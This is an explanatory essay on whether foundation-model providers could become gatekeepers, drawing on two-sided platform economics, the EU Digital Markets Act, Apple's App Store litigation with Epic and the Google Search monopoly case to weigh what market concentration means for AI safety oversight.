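# AI model providers as gatekeeping platforms, and what that means for safety

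## What a gatekeeping platform is, and why it matters for AI safety

In the economics of digital markets, a gatekeeper is a firm that other businesses must go through to reach customers or obtain something they need, and that can therefore set the terms. Apple and Google are the usual examples. A company that wants to put an app on an iPhone has to deal with Apple, which runs the App Store, and a company that wants strangers to find its website depends on where Google's search engine ranks it. Apple and Google make few of those apps and websites, but they control access to them and have used that control to collect fees, favour their own products and, by their own account, protect users.

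A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now sell access to foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that other firms can adapt to many uses. Most firms that build on these models could not afford to make their own, so competition authorities ask whether the model providers will become gatekeepers, as Apple and Google did. This also matters for safety. A model that can repair a company's software can also help a criminal break into it, so someone has to limit what people do with the model, and someone has to check the company that made it. Concentration might make both jobs easier because there are few companies to watch, but it might also leave those companies too powerful for anyone to correct.

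### What a model provider sells

Suppose a firm with no AI model of its own sells a coding tool, in which a software engineer types a request such as "make the login page work on phones" and gets back altered code. The firm is an application developer, meaning it builds a product on a model or platform it does not own. When the engineer presses enter, the tool gathers the relevant files, adds the firm's instructions, and sends them to the model provider through an API, the interface that lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. The provider runs the model and returns text, which the tool turns into edits. The engineer pays the firm a subscription, and the firm pays the provider according to how much text goes in and comes out.

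The provider usually also sells a chat assistant directly to the public, and may well sell a coding tool too. So the tool maker can end up buying its main input from a competitor. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, the competition lawyers Stucke and Ezrachi expect this to become more common, because a better model needs less customising and so takes over work that the application used to do. Their example is a provider that supplies a language-learning app such as Duolingo and then releases its own.

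How exposed a tool maker is to its model provider depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. With a closed model, the provider keeps the trained parameters (the weights), and the tool maker sees neither them nor the training data. The provider can raise the price, withhold its best version, slow the responses or close the account. With an open-weight model, the tool maker downloads the weights, runs them on machines of its choosing and can alter them. It keeps its copy whatever the provider does next. A licence may still restrict how it uses the model. Stucke and Ezrachi point out that Meta's 2024 licence for its downloadable Llama 2 model forbade customers to use the model's outputs to train anyone else's model. But Meta would have to go to court to enforce that, whereas the provider of a closed model can cut off access itself.

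### Why platforms charge one side less

Economists developed most of their understanding of platforms before foundation models existed, starting with a puzzle about prices. Console makers have often sold consoles at a loss and earned the money back from game studios. Makers of personal computer operating systems did the reverse, charging buyers for the system and giving programmers cheap tools. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003) includes a table of such cases, among them newspapers funded by advertisers and shopping malls that offer shoppers free parking. In each case, the platform has a chicken-and-egg problem. Gamers want a console with games and studios want one with gamers, so the platform has to set prices that attract both groups.

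*Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) offers a strict test for when this kind of pricing matters. A market is two-sided if moving part of the platform's fee from the seller to the buyer, while keeping the total fee the same, changes the number of transactions. Value-added tax fails this test because the shelf price adjusts to leave the shop and the customer in the same position whichever of them the state bills. Card payments pass it wherever the card network forbids shops to charge card users extra, because the shop then cannot pass its fee on to the customers who chose to pay by card.

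Armstrong (2005), in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, starts from a different feature, the cross-side effect, in which one group's benefit from joining a platform depends on how many people from the other group join it. Prices then depend mainly on the relative strength of these effects, on whether the platform charges for joining or for each transaction, and on whether each group joins one platform or several. The group that pays less need not be the smaller or poorer one. Peitz (2024), in *The Economic Theory of Two-Sided Platforms*, explains that a monopoly platform tends to subsidise the group whose presence is worth more to the other group, and to make its money from that other group.

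In a simple example, an AI assistant connects users with developers who offer apps inside it. The number of users who join is 10 minus the price they pay. The number of developers who join is 1 plus the number of users, minus the price the developers pay. Each extra user therefore makes the assistant worth 1 more to every developer. Costs are zero.

Suppose first that the company sets the user price as if the user side were a separate business. At a price of p, revenue from users is p × (10 − p), which peaks at 25 when the price is 5 and 5 users join. Developer demand is then 6 minus the developer price, so the best developer price is 3. Three developers join and pay a combined 9, which brings total revenue to 34.

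Now suppose the company considers both sides at once. Cutting the user price from 5 to 4 loses 1 in revenue from users, but it brings in a sixth user, which raises what developers will pay and lifts developer revenue from 9 to 12.25. Cutting from 4 to 3 loses 3 from users and gains 3.75 from developers. Cutting to 2 would lose 5 and gain only 4.25, so the company stops at 3.

| Pricing | User price | Users | Developer price | Developers | Profit |
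|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users priced alone | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 34 |
| Both sides priced jointly | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 37 |
| Users admitted free | 0 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 30.25 |

The formula that Rochet and Tirole derive from Armstrong's model gives the same answer. The company should subtract the value that each user adds for developers from the cost of serving that user, and set the user price as if the result were its cost. Here four developers each gain 1 from an extra user, so a user who costs nothing to serve counts as costing minus 4. A monopolist facing this user demand and a cost of minus 4 charges 3.

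Free admission loses money in this example because each user is worth only 1 to a developer. If that value were about 1.37, the best user price would be zero, and at higher values the company would want to pay people to join. Paying users is often impractical, so many platforms let them join for free instead.

Both users and developers gain from joint pricing, so the lopsided prices alone don't show abuse. Developers pay more under joint pricing (4 against 3), yet more of them join because they reach seven users instead of five. Measured as the difference between what people would have paid and what they did pay, users' gains rise from 12.5 to 24.5 and developers' from 4.5 to 8. A regulator should worry about how much the company could raise the developer price once users have settled in. The example has only one company, so it doesn't show how competition would affect this.

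### Multi-homing and tipping

When platforms compete, the outcome depends on who uses several at once (multi-homes). Suppose each user settles on one assistant while developers put their apps on all of them. Each assistant is then the only way to reach its own users. Providers compete hard for users, perhaps pricing below cost, and charge developers what a monopolist would. Peitz, following Armstrong, calls this a competitive bottleneck. Two or three healthy rivals can each be a gatekeeper, so counting competitors does not show whether gatekeeping exists.

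A platform has less control over access to its users when they also use other platforms, which is called multi-homing. In Rochet and Tirole's example of payment cards, when many American Express customers also carry a Visa card, a merchant can turn American Express away and keep the sale, so Visa has a reason to cut its merchant fee. Belleflamme and Peitz compared markets where both sides use only one platform with markets where one side can join several. They found cases in which the multi-homing side gained and cases in which both sides did, so the textbook conclusion that multi-homing hurts the side that does it and helps the other doesn't always hold.

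A market tips when it moves to one or two winners because size itself attracts more customers. *Platforms and network effects* (Belleflamme and Peitz, 2016) gives an example of how little this can take. Each person values a service at some amount between 0 and 1, spread evenly across the population, plus twice the share of the population that uses it. The price is 1.5. If nobody is expected to join, nobody does. If everybody is expected to join, everybody does, because the service is worth at least 2 to each of them. If half are expected to join, half do, but a small change in expectations upsets this balance. If people expect 60 per cent to join, everyone whose own value exceeds 0.3 will join, which is 70 per cent. If they then expect 70 per cent, 90 per cent join, and after that everyone does. If they start by expecting 40 per cent, the share falls to zero in the same way.

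The product, price and people are the same in each case, and only the expectation differs. This is why platforms spend so heavily at the start, and why their generous early terms are a poor guide to later ones. Stucke and Ezrachi compare this to a Venus flytrap: a platform attracts developers with openness and low fees, then closes once they have nowhere else to go.

### Two routes to gatekeeping

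It is tempting to apply all this to model providers wholesale. Only part of their business fits.

An assistant with apps inside it is a two-sided platform. It stands between a large public and the developers, shops or advertisers who want to reach that public, and its provider can decide who appears, in what order and at what price. A provider that sells model access to the maker of a coding tool instead supplies an input, which is a bottleneck input if the tool maker can get it from few or no other sellers.

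Hagiu and Wright (2015), in *Multi-Sided Platforms*, define a platform by two conditions. The two sides deal with each other directly, and they, not the platform, control the main terms between them. Each side also affiliates with the platform by making an investment specific to it, such as buying the console or learning to program for the phone. An input supplier fails the second condition, even if its input is essential. Their example is the personal computer. Software developers spent years learning Microsoft's Windows, and users bought Windows machines to get the software. Intel's processor was just as necessary to every program, but developers wrote few programs specially for Intel, so Microsoft benefited from users and developers attracting each other.

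The provider behind the coding tool is in Intel's position in this respect. The engineer has a contract with the tool maker, who sets the subscription price and decides what the tool does. The arrangement also fails Rochet and Tirole's test. If the provider charged each engineer a dollar a month directly and took a dollar per engineer off the tool maker's bill, the tool maker could cut its subscription by a dollar, and everyone's finances would be the same as before. The provider has no second group to attract, so it has no reason to subsidise one side for the sake of the other.

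The market for AI models, which developers use as an input, can concentrate because training is expensive or because a large provider learns from its customers' traffic. Stucke and Ezrachi emphasize the second possibility. In their account, developers send data through the API, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more developers. This can happen only where contracts allow the provider to train on customers' data, and business contracts often forbid it. Stucke and Ezrachi also list forces that work against concentration, including cheaper computing, better open-weight models and easy switching between providers. Their evidence dates from 2024, and much of what they describe is what providers could do to dependent firms, with fewer examples of what providers had done.

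For the coding tool, the practical question is how hard it is to change models. Redirecting requests is quick, but rewriting and retesting the instructions for a model that responds differently takes longer, and the effort is wasted if customers chose the tool for one particular model. A tool that already offers several models is multi-homing, so a provider does less damage by refusing to supply it.

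How a firm becomes a gatekeeper also affects the remedy. When a firm controls a bottleneck input, the complaint is usually a refusal to deal, meaning that the firm declines to supply a customer or competitor. The natural remedy is a neutrality rule, which requires the firm to serve similarly placed customers on the same terms. On a two-sided platform, the complaint is more often self-preferencing, meaning that the owner ranks or equips its own products better than those of rivals that depend on the platform. Regulators may then demand interoperability, so that a rival's product can use the same technical features as the owner's.

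A company can move from one route to the other. Hagiu and Wright contrast McDonald's, which in 2015 had no loyalty card covering its American franchises, with Subway, which did. Subway's customers had joined Subway's own program, while a McDonald's customer was visiting one particular restaurant. A model provider could make the same change by having the engineer sign in to the coding tool with a provider account, or by moving the tool inside its own assistant. The tool maker would then depend on the provider for customers as well as for the model.

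### The test in European law

The European Union defines gatekeepers in its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which governs the competitive conduct of the largest platforms. Under Article 3, the European Commission designates a firm as a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, provides a "core platform service" that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users, and has an entrenched and durable position or will foreseeably have one soon.

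Each condition has numerical thresholds. The Commission presumes significant impact if the firm offers the same service in at least three member states and had either annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It presumes an important gateway if the service had at least 45 million monthly end users and at least 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year. If the service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years, the Commission presumes the firm's position is entrenched. A firm above the thresholds may argue that it does not belong on the list, and the Commission may add a firm below them after a market investigation.

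The DMA's wording suits a two-sided platform far better than a bottleneck input. It counts businesses that reach their customers through the service, and a coding tool does not reach its subscribers through the company that supplies its model. The law's list of core platform services also consists mostly of two-sided platforms. It includes search engines, app stores, operating systems and virtual assistants, but not foundation models. Cloud computing is on the list too, although renting out servers looks much more like selling an input. In November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and a third into whether the DMA's duties can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing.

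The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven designated gatekeepers as of April 2026 (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft), with 23 services between them. None of these services was a virtual assistant or a cloud service. Many respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted it to extend the law to AI and cloud services. The Commission decided not to amend the law but said it would assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants. If they did, the law would cover an assistant with shops and apps inside it. It would probably still not cover a company that only sold model access through an API, however many firms depended on it.

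### Who checks whom

Safety oversight means checking and limiting harm from AI. The term covers three different relationships, and confusing them leads to errors in arguments about concentration.

Provider oversight is a model provider's monitoring and control of how its customers use its models. With a closed model, every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can filter requests, refuse some and suspend accounts. This oversight is often indirect. In the coding example, the provider has a contract with the tool maker and may know nothing about the engineer, who could be maintaining a hospital's website or preparing to attack it. An open-weight model removes most of this oversight, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them where the provider can't see.

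Under state oversight, a government may require tests from the provider before release, demand accident reports, or restrict who may buy. Officials need legal powers and enough expertise to use them. They also need to know which companies to approach.

Outside oversight comes from people who are neither the provider nor the state, such as academic researchers, auditors, journalists and customers. They can check the provider's and the government's claims only if they have something to examine. Stucke and Ezrachi note that developers who use an API learn little about a model's workings, safety limits or risks. Downloadable weights give outsiders much more to study but put the model beyond the provider's control, so releasing them can strengthen outside oversight while weakening the provider's.

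Provider oversight and gatekeeping also rely on the same power to cut off access. A provider that closes a coding tool's account may be stopping misuse or getting rid of a rival, and outsiders can't easily tell which. OpenAI's terms, as Stucke and Ezrachi quote them, forbade customers to use the model's output to develop competing models, a rule that protects OpenAI's business whether or not it protects anyone else. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever defended secrecy on safety grounds, arguing that powerful models would one day make it easy to do great harm. Stucke and Ezrachi accept that such fears may justify keeping parts of a system closed, but not that they explain the ban on competing.

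On the effect of concentration itself, there are two hypotheses.

A few firms are easier to supervise than many, because a government can send inspectors to five companies but not to five thousand. If a closed model turns out to help people make weapons, its provider can correct it once, and every product built on it changes too. Having fewer firms may also reduce the hurry to release models. Stucke and Ezrachi concede that rivalry has pushed companies to release models with known faults, which they call "toxic competition". Their concession carries some weight because they want more competition in this market. But two or three giants racing each other could hurry just as much as twenty smaller firms.

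The second hypothesis is that a few firms are harder to discipline. Customers who are locked in cannot punish a careless provider by leaving. A flaw in a model that everyone uses affects everyone, and the provider may be able to push the cost onto downstream firms. Economic power also tends to become political power, and a government that runs its own services on a company's model will hesitate to punish that company. Stucke and Ezrachi illustrate the point with Meta, whose shares rose by more than 20 per cent just after senators had berated its chief executive over harm to children. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Meta had in the meantime reported strong profits and announced its first dividend. Their better argument is that antitrust cases take years, and court remedies in digital markets have usually arrived after the market tipped.

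Both hypotheses could be true, because supervising a company means finding out what it is doing and telling it to do something else, while disciplining it means imposing consequences if it refuses. Having few companies makes it easier to find out what they are doing. Whether it also helps to change their conduct depends on what the state or customers can credibly threaten, and a threat to stop using a model is weaker when the next-best model is much worse. The first hypothesis can be tested on cases where a gatekeeper justified its control on safety grounds and someone could check whether users were in fact safer. The second can be tested on cases where a court, a regulator or a large customer told a gatekeeper to change its conduct, by looking at how long the change took and how much of it lasted.

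## Apple's App Store: control justified by security

Apple says that iPhones are safer because Apple decides which apps run on them. Few gatekeepers have had to defend such a claim in as much detail as Apple did after Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, sued it in 2020 over the App Store's rules and fees. At trial, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, heard from Apple's executives and expert witnesses and saw its internal documents. Her 2021 decision distinguished checking apps from being their only supplier, a distinction Apple had no interest in making.

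### How the control works

A small firm that wants to sell a meditation app to iPhone owners pays Apple $99 a year to join the developer programme, accepts a licence to Apple's software tools and builds the app. It then submits the app to Apple, whose automatic tools and human reviewers check it against Apple's guidelines. If the app passes, Apple signs it, adding a cryptographic mark that the phone checks for before running the program. In the United States, the firm can offer the signed app to the public only through the App Store, not on its own website or in someone else's shop, although companies may distribute private apps to their own staff.

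When a customer buys a $10 subscription inside the app, the payment goes through Apple's in-app purchase system. Apple's standard commission is 30 per cent, so it keeps $3 and passes $7 to the firm. It takes no commission on physical goods, and a bank with a free app pays only the $99 developer fee. Until the courts intervened, Apple also banned steering, so the firm could not include a button or link in its app telling customers they could subscribe more cheaply on its website.

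Apple enforces its safety rules and its business rules with the same mechanism, its signature on each app. Developers can't skip the review, because the phone runs only what Apple has signed. They can't skip the commission either, because Apple can refuse to sign an app that avoids it.

### What the trial found about security

Gonzalez Rogers accepted part of Apple's case. In passages that MacStories quotes, she found that distributing apps only through the App Store increased security in a "narrow" sense, mainly by stopping social engineering, in which a criminal tricks the user instead of hacking the device. She also saw little dispute that completely unrestricted sideloading (installing apps from outside the store) would increase malware. Witnesses on both sides agreed that protecting users was a legitimate reason for restrictions. Small developers also benefited, because people who trust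 the store will try apps from unfamiliar firms. But developers suffered delays and mistaken rejections.

But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021) traced most of these benefits to app review, and Apple does not have to be the only distributor to review apps. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, testified that Apple could review an app and return it to the developer to distribute elsewhere. Apple already does something similar on the Mac, where it scans programs with automatic tools and "notarises" the ones that pass. Mac owners can install notarised programs from anywhere, and they get a warning if a program is not notarised. Apple considered a comparable arrangement while developing the iPhone's software, and its staff wrote then that signing an app "does not imply a specific distribution method". Epic also suggested that Apple could certify other app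 stores and let each store check its own apps.

Federighi replied that the Mac had a malware problem, and that 110 instances had got through in 2020 despite notarisation. Gonzalez Rogers gave this little weight. Federighi had said in his deposition that he had no data comparing malware rates on the two systems, and he acknowledged at trial that Apple had tools for collecting malware data on the Mac but none for the iPhone. Apple had also consistently described the Mac as safe before the lawsuit. Gonzalez Rogers added that a worse record on the Mac would only show the limits of automatic scanning, since Apple could apply its fuller human review to apps it did not sell.

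The fraud figures that Apple publishes each year have a similar gap. For 2024, it reported that it had stopped more than $2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions and rejected more than 1.9 million app submissions. Some of that work very likely protected users, but the figures count only what Apple caught, by its own definitions, and the rejections include apps that were merely unreliable. They don't show how many harmful apps got through, or how many Apple would have caught if it had also reviewed apps for other stores. The judge applied the same standard to Epic and found that its examples of fraud on the App Store did not prove that the store was insecure in general.

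In its proposed findings for the trial, Apple (2021) made a better argument, that Google had been tightening its own screening of apps and moving towards a system like Apple's. If so, a competitor with good reason to save money had concluded that screening was worth paying for. This supports reviewing apps, but it does little to justify making the App Store the only source of apps, because Google allowed people to install Android apps from outside its store throughout.

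Apple's case was weakest on payments. It argued that handling all purchases in one place helped it spot fraud, but its system processed at most 3 per cent of in-app purchases, so other payment companies had more data to learn from. It also claimed to verify that customers received the digital goods they paid for, but its head of pricing testified that Apple only asks the developer.

Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Apple had ever calculated its 30 per cent rate from the value developers received. She called Apple's arguments for the rate "pretextual", but accepted that Apple deserved some payment for its technology. She also observed that game developers appeared to subsidise most other developers. Such uneven charges are normal on a two-sided platform, but they are unrelated to keeping phones safe.

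Despite these findings, Epic lost most of the case. The judge dismissed the antitrust claims and let Apple keep requiring in-app purchases to go through its own system. But she held that Apple's ban on steering users to other ways of paying broke California's unfair competition law by preventing them from making an informed choice. In September 2021 she ordered Apple to stop prohibiting buttons and links to those alternatives.

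### How Apple responded to the order

Apple appealed, lost on this point, and ran out of appeals on 16 January 2024, the day it introduced its new rules. In a December 2025 opinion, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described how Apple had designed them. The opinion appears in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026).

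In 2023 Apple studied two ways to comply. It could charge nothing on purchases made through links and tightly restrict what the links looked like, or it could lift most of the restrictions and charge 27 per cent. It chose to keep the tight restrictions and also charge 27 per cent. Apple set that rate by taking 3 points off its usual 30 to allow for the cost of processing a payment, and it believed this discount was too small for many developers to bother with links.

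Apple also studied "breakage", its term for the share of customers who abandon a purchase because a website is less convenient than a tap on the phone. It calculated that above a certain level of breakage, a developer would lose more by linking out than it saved in commission. Suppose that taking a $10 payment on the web costs the meditation app's developer 50 cents.

| How the customer pays | Apple takes | Payment costs | The firm keeps | Share of buyers the firm can lose before the link stops paying |
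|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the app | $3.00 | None | $7.00 | Not applicable |
| By link, 27 per cent commission | $2.70 | $0.50 | $6.80 | None |
| By link, 15 per cent commission | $1.50 | $0.50 | $8.00 | 12.5 per cent |
| By link, no commission | None | $0.50 | $9.50 | About 26 per cent |

With a 27 per cent commission, the firm loses money on the link even if every customer completes the purchase. Apple's design rules also ensured that some would not. A developer could show the link once, in one place, away from any page that sold the same thing through Apple. The link had to use one of five approved wordings with no visible button around it, and it could not log the customer in. Anyone who tapped it saw a warning that Apple took no responsibility for privacy or security when people paid on a website.

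By the May 2024 hearings, Apple had no evidence that any large developer had accepted these terms. Gonzalez Rogers suspected that Apple was withholding information about how it had reached its decision and ordered it to hand over the documents. They included a consultant's report, dated January 2024, that Apple had presented as the basis for its commission, but Apple appeared to have settled on the rate in July 2023. In April 2025 she held Apple in civil contempt and banned any commission on purchases made outside an app. She also limited Apple to a neutral message for customers leaving the app, and referred the company and one of its officers to prosecutors for possible criminal contempt.

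The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but thought that a permanent ban on any commission went too far for a civil sanction. Apple was entitled to "some compensation" for technology that directly supported linked purchases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025). The judges suggested a fee based on costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for coordinating the links, "but no more". Apple (2026) quotes that last phrase in a court filing to argue that the limit depends on the contempt finding and should end when that finding does. The judges also said that the fee should not cover Apple's security and privacy features, as MacRumors' *Apple Wins Ability to Charge Fees on External Payment Links* (2025) reported, so Apple can no longer use security to justify its fees, as it had partly done before.

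Gonzalez Rogers has not yet approved a fee for purchases made through external links, and Apple cannot charge one until she does, as eWeek's *Apple Wants Up to 15% of External App Purchases* explains. In August 2026 Apple asked for 15 per cent on standard apps, 10 per cent on subscription renewals and apps in certain partner programmes, and 5 per cent for small businesses, according to MLex's *Apple proposes 5% to 15% commissions on US linked-out app purchases* (2026). Apple and Epic are still disputing documents that Apple has withheld, and Apple has until 8 December to hand over a sample of them, according to Levytam's *Judge Orders Apple to Produce 3,200-Document Sample for Epic Games* (2026).

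The Supreme Court has taken up the contempt finding, with oral argument scheduled for 11 January 2027 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). Constantin expects a ruling by the end of June (*Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*, 2026). In August Justice Kagan refused to pause the proceedings over the fee in the meantime.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), the question before the justices is whether a court can punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not mention the conduct. Apple reasonably argues that an order must clearly forbid something before a court can punish a company for doing it. In its brief, the US government formally supports neither side but agrees with Apple on this point, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of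 Apple's arguments* (2026). The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a purely literal reading would send the winning party back to court repeatedly to close loopholes. It also found that two of Apple's link rules broke the literal words of the order, so a win for Apple on the "spirit" question might not clear it entirely.

The ruling that forced Apple to allow usable links came three years and seven months after the 2021 order, which concerned only a button. That delay bears on whether governments could discipline a dominant AI company. A judge who ordered a model provider to stop favouring its own coding tool, for example, would be regulating a product that changes every few months. If the Supreme Court sides with Apple, that judge would have to list in advance every way the provider might get around the order.

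### Other ways to get apps in Europe

The EU went further than Gonzalez Rogers. Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act has required Apple to let people install apps and app stores from sources other than Apple. Apple may still protect the phone, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. It checks every iPhone app in the EU, whichever store the app comes from, through a notarisation process that combines automatic scanning with some human review. The process covers security and basic accuracy but leaves out most of the App Store's rules on content and business. This is close to the model Gonzalez Rogers had described as achievable.

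Several rival stores now operate on European iPhones, including Epic's. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which reviews the law's first two years, notes that public data on how many people use them are hard to find. Epic's store added apps every month in 2025, though fewer for iPhones than for Android. Developers can also offer apps directly from their websites, and the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists emulators for old video games among the things they can now distribute on iPhones.

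The Commission opened an investigation in June 2024 into the fees, eligibility rules and installation steps that Apple attached to the new routes. In April 2025 it told Apple that its preliminary view was that these terms broke the law, and a year later the case was still open. Meanwhile, Apple changed the installation steps. Epic, which is a party to the dispute, reported its own figures showing that the share of people who gave up while installing its store fell from 65 per cent to 25 per cent after an iPhone software update in July 2025. If those figures are roughly right, the old steps had been turning away about 40 of every 100 people who tried to install the store. Some of them may have been better off stopping, but an equally careful warning with fewer steps would presumably have stopped them too.

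On payments, the Commission found in April 2025 that Apple had broken the steering rule, and Apple appealed. The law lets Apple charge for initially introducing a customer to a developer, but not otherwise for letting the developer promote offers elsewhere. Apple has also dropped its contractual requirement that developers use its payment system in the EU, but several developers who wanted to offer another system told the Commission that the steering terms still made this impractical.

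Europe has not yet produced the data that would settle the security argument. The Commission's assessment of the new app stores covers competition, take-up and friction, but gives no rate of malware or fraud on iPhones before and after the change. The lack of these figures doesn't show that the new routes are safe, particularly while few people use them. A proper test would compare harm per installation for App Store apps, for notarised apps from other stores, and for similar apps in countries where the App Store has no rival. Apple is best placed to supply the numbers, and a regulator could demand them as a condition of any restriction that Apple defends on security grounds. Apple's fees need a separate justification, because showing that a security check is worth keeping doesn't show that the fee attached to it is justified.

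### Using the gate on AI apps and for governments

App review suits software that does roughly the same thing each time, because a reviewer can see what it does by trying it. An image generator is harder to review because its output depends on what the user asks for. The nearest precedent is social media. Apple does not read every post on a social network, so it requires the network to moderate its own content, and it removed Parler from the App Store for inadequate moderation.

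Grok, xAI's chatbot, raised the same issue in January 2026. Users had been getting it to make sexual images of real people, including by undressing women in photographs. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove both the Grok app and the app for X, the social network that includes Grok, until the problem was fixed. Apple kept both in its store. Removing them would have cut new iPhone customers off from a large social network, and people could still have reached Grok through a web browser, so the case for removal was less clear than the senators suggested. A store's owner also has more to lose by removing X than by removing an unknown developer's app.

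That same month the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, used simple searches to find dozens of apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could undress people in photographs. Apple's reviewers had approved each of the apps in its store, even though its guidelines forbid apps for that purpose. After the group identified them, Apple removed many of them, and it could stop new downloads on every iPhone at once. Apple's control over the store was therefore useful, but mostly because outsiders were checking what it had approved.

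Apple's power to remove harmful apps quickly also lets it remove other apps quickly. On 2 October 2025 it removed ICEBlock, an iPhone app for reporting nearby sightings of US immigration agents, along with similar apps. Pam Bondi, then the US attorney general, said her department had demanded the removal. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks to officers, and the government had argued that the app exposed agents to attack. The developer, Joshua Aaron, replied that ICEBlock was no different from apps that let drivers warn each other of speed traps. He later sued the government, alleging that it had violated his right to free speech.

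No court had ordered the removal or weighed the risk to officers against the public's interest in knowing where they were. The government had to persuade only Apple, which had other business with the government to consider. People who already had ICEBlock could keep using it, but nobody else in the United States could install it, because the App Store is the only public source of iPhone apps there. Europe's rules would not necessarily have changed this. Apple can withdraw its notarisation from an app in any store, so a government that persuades Apple can still get the app blocked in all of them.

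## Google Search: defaults, quality and court remedies

Google can't block rival search engines the way Apple can keep an app off the iPhone by refusing to sign it. Anyone can use Microsoft's Bing for free in any browser, though few people do. In August 2024, Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had still maintained its monopoly illegally by paying other companies to make Google the default search engine.

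### How defaults, payments and data reinforced one another

When someone with a new iPhone types "running shoes" into Apple's Safari browser, the search goes to Google, which returns links and adverts. If the person taps an advert, the shop pays Google, and Google passes a share to Apple. An economist testifying for Google disclosed that the share was 36 per cent. Google had default-search deals with many other companies, and the California Lawyers Association names Mozilla, Verizon, AT&T, Samsung and Motorola among them.

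Mehta found that Google paid $26.3 billion under these contracts in 2021, nearly four times its other search-specific costs combined. Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022. About half of all US searches went through browsers and search boxes covered by the contracts, and another fifth went through copies of Google's Chrome browser that users had installed themselves. In 2020 Google handled 89.2 per cent of general searches in the United States, and Bing, in second place, handled about 6 per cent. On mobile devices Google's share was 94.9 per cent.

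Bing is the default search engine in Microsoft's Edge browser and gets about 80 per cent of searches there, compared with 6 per cent overall. The comparison overstates the effect of the default, because people who dislike Bing may have left Edge altogether, but the gap is hard to explain by taste alone.

Search engines also use people's clicks to improve their results. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first link and settle on the third, the engine moves the third one up. Any engine gets enough searches for common phrases to do this, but only a large one gets enough for rare phrases. Mehta cited a comparison of 3.7 million distinct phrases typed into Google or Bing, in which 93 per cent appeared only on Google and 4.8 per cent only on Bing. He also noted that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much user data as Google gets in 13 months.

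Better results and more advertisers bring in more money per search, which helps pay for future default placements. If Google earned $10 from every hundred iPhone searches and paid Apple $3.60, a weaker engine earning $6 from the same searches would have to give up 60 per cent of its revenue to match that payment. If a fifth of users switched back to Google, the weaker engine would earn only $4.80 and have to give up 75 per cent, leaving little to spend on improving its results. The Department of Justice (2025) calls this a "self-reinforcing cycle of monopolization".

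Google argued that Apple simply picked the better product. Apple's Eddy Cue supported this, testifying that no price Microsoft could offer would persuade Apple to switch to Bing, and Mehta agreed that Google had the best search engine. But he found that the contracts had also deprived rivals of the searches they needed to improve. He held that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in two markets, general search and the text adverts that appear beside its results.

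### Raising prices and lowering quality

Because Google charges searchers nothing, Mehta looked for monopoly power in the prices advertisers paid and the quality of the search results.

Google sells text adverts by auction. It scores each advert by multiplying the bid by the predicted share of viewers who will click, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up's score. For example, a shoe shop bids $10 a click and Google predicts that 10 per cent of viewers will click its advert, giving a score of 1.00. A rival bids $8 with a prediction of 5 per cent and scores 0.40. The shop wins and pays $4, the lowest bid that would have matched the rival's score. If Google instead scored the rival's advert as if 5.25 per cent of viewers would click it, the rival's score would rise to 0.42 and the shop would pay $4.20, even though neither bid had changed. The shop would have no way of telling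 why the price went up.

Google used such adjustments. Jerry Dischler, then a senior executive in its advertising business, testified that they could raise prices by 5 per cent for a typical advertiser, and that Google tended not to tell advertisers. Mehta found that Google kept the increases small so that advertisers would mistake them for ordinary auction price changes, and that it set them without looking at rivals' prices. Although a higher price can reflect a better advert, a company facing real competition would want to know what its competitors charged.

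The evidence on quality was a 2020 study in which Google concluded that it would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. Mehta reasoned that the power to let a product get worse without losing customers is proof of monopoly, just as the power to raise prices is.

The study is evidence of what Google could have done, but it doesn't prove that Google made its results worse on purpose. Revenue is also a poor measure of whether people are satisfied, because someone who gets a bad answer may search again and see more adverts. And people may take years to abandon a habit, longer than a company's test is likely to run. Mehta credited Google with steady innovation, although he also found that the contracts had reduced everyone's incentive to invest in search. Still, going by Google's own figures, the fear of losing business wasn't what kept its results good.

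### Is safety a kind of quality?

If a search company can let its results get worse without losing revenue, a dominant model provider might be able to let its safety work get worse, for instance by testing new models less or running cheaper filters. Competition lawyers already treat privacy as part of quality, since a free service that collects more data about its users gives them a worse deal, and safety seems to be part of quality too.

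Competition gives model providers a reason to fix some harms. If a bank's customer chatbot invents account terms or reveals someone's balance, the bank will find out, bear the cost and look for another provider. If there is no good alternative, the current provider has less reason to fix the fault. The lesson from Google Search, that a dominant firm has less reason to maintain quality, applies almost unchanged to these harms.

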